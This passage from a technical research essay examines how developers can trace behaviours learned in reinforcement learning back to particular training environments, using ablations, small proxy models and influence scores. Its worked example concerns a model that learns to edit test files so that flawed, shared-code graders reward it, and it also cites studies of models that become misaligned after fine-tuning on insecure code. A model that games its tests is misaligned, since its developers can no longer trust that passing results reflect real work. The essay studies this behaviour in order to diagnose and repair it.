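Short late runs can also have large effects simply because they are recent. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used reinforcement learning on code, math, question answering and creative writing in turn. A short return to math then raised the math score from 57.7 to 66.0. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that science accuracy fell by 12.9 points when math training followed science training. The short runs also all start from the same checkpoint, so any quirks of that checkpoint can affect all of them. The developer needs to repeat the runs from several checkpoints to know whether a result holds in general.

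Gradients can shorten the list of pairs to test. If a developer removes only the ten pairs with the largest pairwise influence terms and trains on each mixture four times, the test takes 124 runs, including all the single removals, instead of 844. This works only if interacting environments stand out in the gradients, and they may not. Ding, Xiong and Yang found that gradients from different domains can be almost at right angles, which would normally suggest independence, even when training on one domain substantially damages performance on another. According to their analysis, the conflict occurs in small parts of the network that the reasoning domains share, so comparing whole gradients can miss it.

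### Whether small models show the same behavior

Training smaller proxy models saves the most compute, and it often works for predicting ordinary performance. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), datamodels fitted to image classifiers 1,000 times smaller than the reference model predicted its losses nearly as well as datamodels fitted to the reference model itself, but both predicted them poorly, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.21. Mao and Du's pairwise model, fitted to networks with 1 million parameters, ranked 64 mixtures for a 1-billion-parameter model with a correlation of 0.975.

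Results from small proxy models can depend on minor training choices. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could reverse which of two pretraining datasets looked better. They ranked 23 data recipes with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

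That remedy makes interactions harder to detect. The researchers explain that a tiny learning rate works because it suppresses higher-order effects, including interactions. In one training step, a source's separate effect is proportional to the learning rate, but the pairwise effect of two sources is proportional to the square of that rate. Dividing the learning rate by 100 therefore divides the separate effects by 100 and the interaction by 10,000. A proxy trained this way may rank whole datasets correctly but show hardly any interaction between them.

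Tests on smaller models can miss rare behaviors. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, insecure code consistently misaligned only two very large open models, so a developer who tested that dataset on a smaller model would probably have approved it. One 20-billion-parameter model was better aligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Bad medical advice affected all 12 models, so a small model would have revealed the problem with that dataset. Short runs can also miss misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40 in either run, and in the one run where its base version became misaligned, the effect was still not significant at step 36.

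In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prediction across models more broadly. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, measured 16 kinds of failure with multiple-choice questions, and tried to predict which failures would increase in the five most capable models. Their best forecaster used a language model's assessment of the dataset, the model's failure rate before fine-tuning, and how often each failure had appeared in other training runs. It scored 0.801, where 0.5 is chance, and did better than language models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data.

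Results from weaker models are therefore not a dependable substitute for testing the stronger one. However, the comparison partly reflects how well the language models used those results. The choice of dataset also explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model, which is encouraging for using weaker models as proxies. Each test used one fine-tuning dataset, and neither this study nor Schreiber and Goldstein's tested whether a small model preserves an interaction between two sources.

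The most serious danger is that the proxy lacks a capability the behavior depends on. Suppose a small model cannot learn to find the test file, even with C. It never edits the tests, so all eight mixtures of A, B and C score zero. Repeating the experiment would make the result more precise but still misleading. Before using a proxy to look for causes, a developer should train it on the full mixture and confirm that the behavior appears in the same form. Different tricks, such as those Khalifa and colleagues' models used on the same number puzzle, may have different causes.

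### Why reinforcement learning makes this harder

Removing an environment changes the model's later rollouts in all the others. The measured effect of removal therefore includes both the loss of that environment's own updates and the effects of the changed rollouts elsewhere. This is the right quantity for predicting what removal will do, but measuring it directly requires new training runs.

Chance differences in whether a run discovers a hack also add noise. Suppose each run has an even chance of discovering a hack, and the final model hacks 60% of the time if it does and 0% if it doesn't. The standard deviation across runs is then 30 percentage points, and no model hacks at the average rate of 30%. Counting how many runs discover the hack is more informative than averaging their final rates.

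Studies disagree about how much environments affect one another. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four domains, both jointly and separately. Joint training did clearly worse in math, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found no strong signs of interference in its setup. The gap between joint and separate training is a simple difference. To measure an interaction involving math, for example, researchers would also need to know how the other three domains affect a model that never trains on math.

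Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid part of the problem by attributing behavior within one round of training. Each round collects a batch of rollouts and then updates the model on it, so the data stays fixed within the round. They score each record by how closely its gradient matches that of a target, such as the probability of a particular action. They warn that ignoring how updates affect later data over a whole run could produce errors that grow exponentially from round to round.

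To check the scores, they removed the records that seemed to harm performance in a round and repeated that round's updates from the same starting weights. This consistently improved performance. The most harmful records tended to be those where the algorithm had misjudged how good an action was. Filtering every round this way reduced the number of rounds needed to match standard training by 20% to 67% in games and simulated control tasks. In a test that used RLHF to make a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic, filtering reduced total running time to about a quarter. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the effect of removing several records is not the sum of their individual effects.

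Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, so they do not predict what would happen if a developer left an environment out of training from the start. In the example, the scores would probably be higher for A and B than for C, as in-run Shapley values would be. They could still show roughly when the rewarded test edits began to shape the model, which would help a developer choose an earlier checkpoint for short runs.

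### Tracing the test edits to A, B and C

Suppose A, B and C are among 20 environments, and the final model edits the tests in 60% of new tasks. The other 17 environments have no effect on this, but the developer doesn't know that. A smaller model trained on the full mixture also edits the tests about 60% of the time, and in the same way, so the developer uses it as the proxy. The rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across repeated runs.

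Before retraining anything without an environment, the developer reads the rollouts and finds rewarded test edits in A and B. Their graders turn out to share code. This makes them suspects, but it doesn't show that either one matters to the final behavior. The runs then proceed in this order:

| Runs | Rate of test edits | What the result justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 on the full mixture | About 60% | The behavior is reproducible, and the developer has a rough estimate of the noise |
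| 20, each without one environment | About 0% without C, about 60% otherwise | Removing C would stop the edits; no other single removal would |
| 1 more without A, 1 more without B, 2 without both | About 60%, 60% and 0% | A and B are redundant, and the mixture needs at least one of them for the behavior |
| 2 with A's grader repaired, 2 with both repaired | About 60%, then 0% | The flaws in the graders, not the tasks themselves, sustain the behavior |

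The plan takes 32 runs. After the third step, the estimated interaction between A and B is −60 points with a standard error of 6.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Detecting a smaller effect would take more repeats. Dropping C after the second step would have been a mistake, even though that step's results alone supported it, because the last step shows that the developer can stop the edits and keep all three environments.

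If the rate had stayed at 60% after the developer removed both A and B, some other source would also have been enough to sustain the behavior. The developer would then look for more flawed graders rather than rule out A and B as causes.

Without the clue from the shared code, the developer would know only that C was necessary. Testing every pair of the other 19 environments would take 171 runs. Removing a random ten of the 19 in each run, while keeping C, would take fewer. Both A and B would be removed in about 26% of these runs, so the edits would stop in about five of 20 runs. A and B would be missing from all five, while any other given environment would have only about a 2% chance of being missing from all five. The method assumes that removing so many environments doesn't stop the edits for some other reason, so the developer would still have to confirm the result by removing only A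 and B from the full mixture.

The last run trains the large model with both graders repaired and C still in the mixture. If the model no longer edits the tests, the repair has worked at full scale. If it still does, it may have found a flaw that the proxy was too weak to exploit, and the developer has to look for that flaw in the large model's rollouts.
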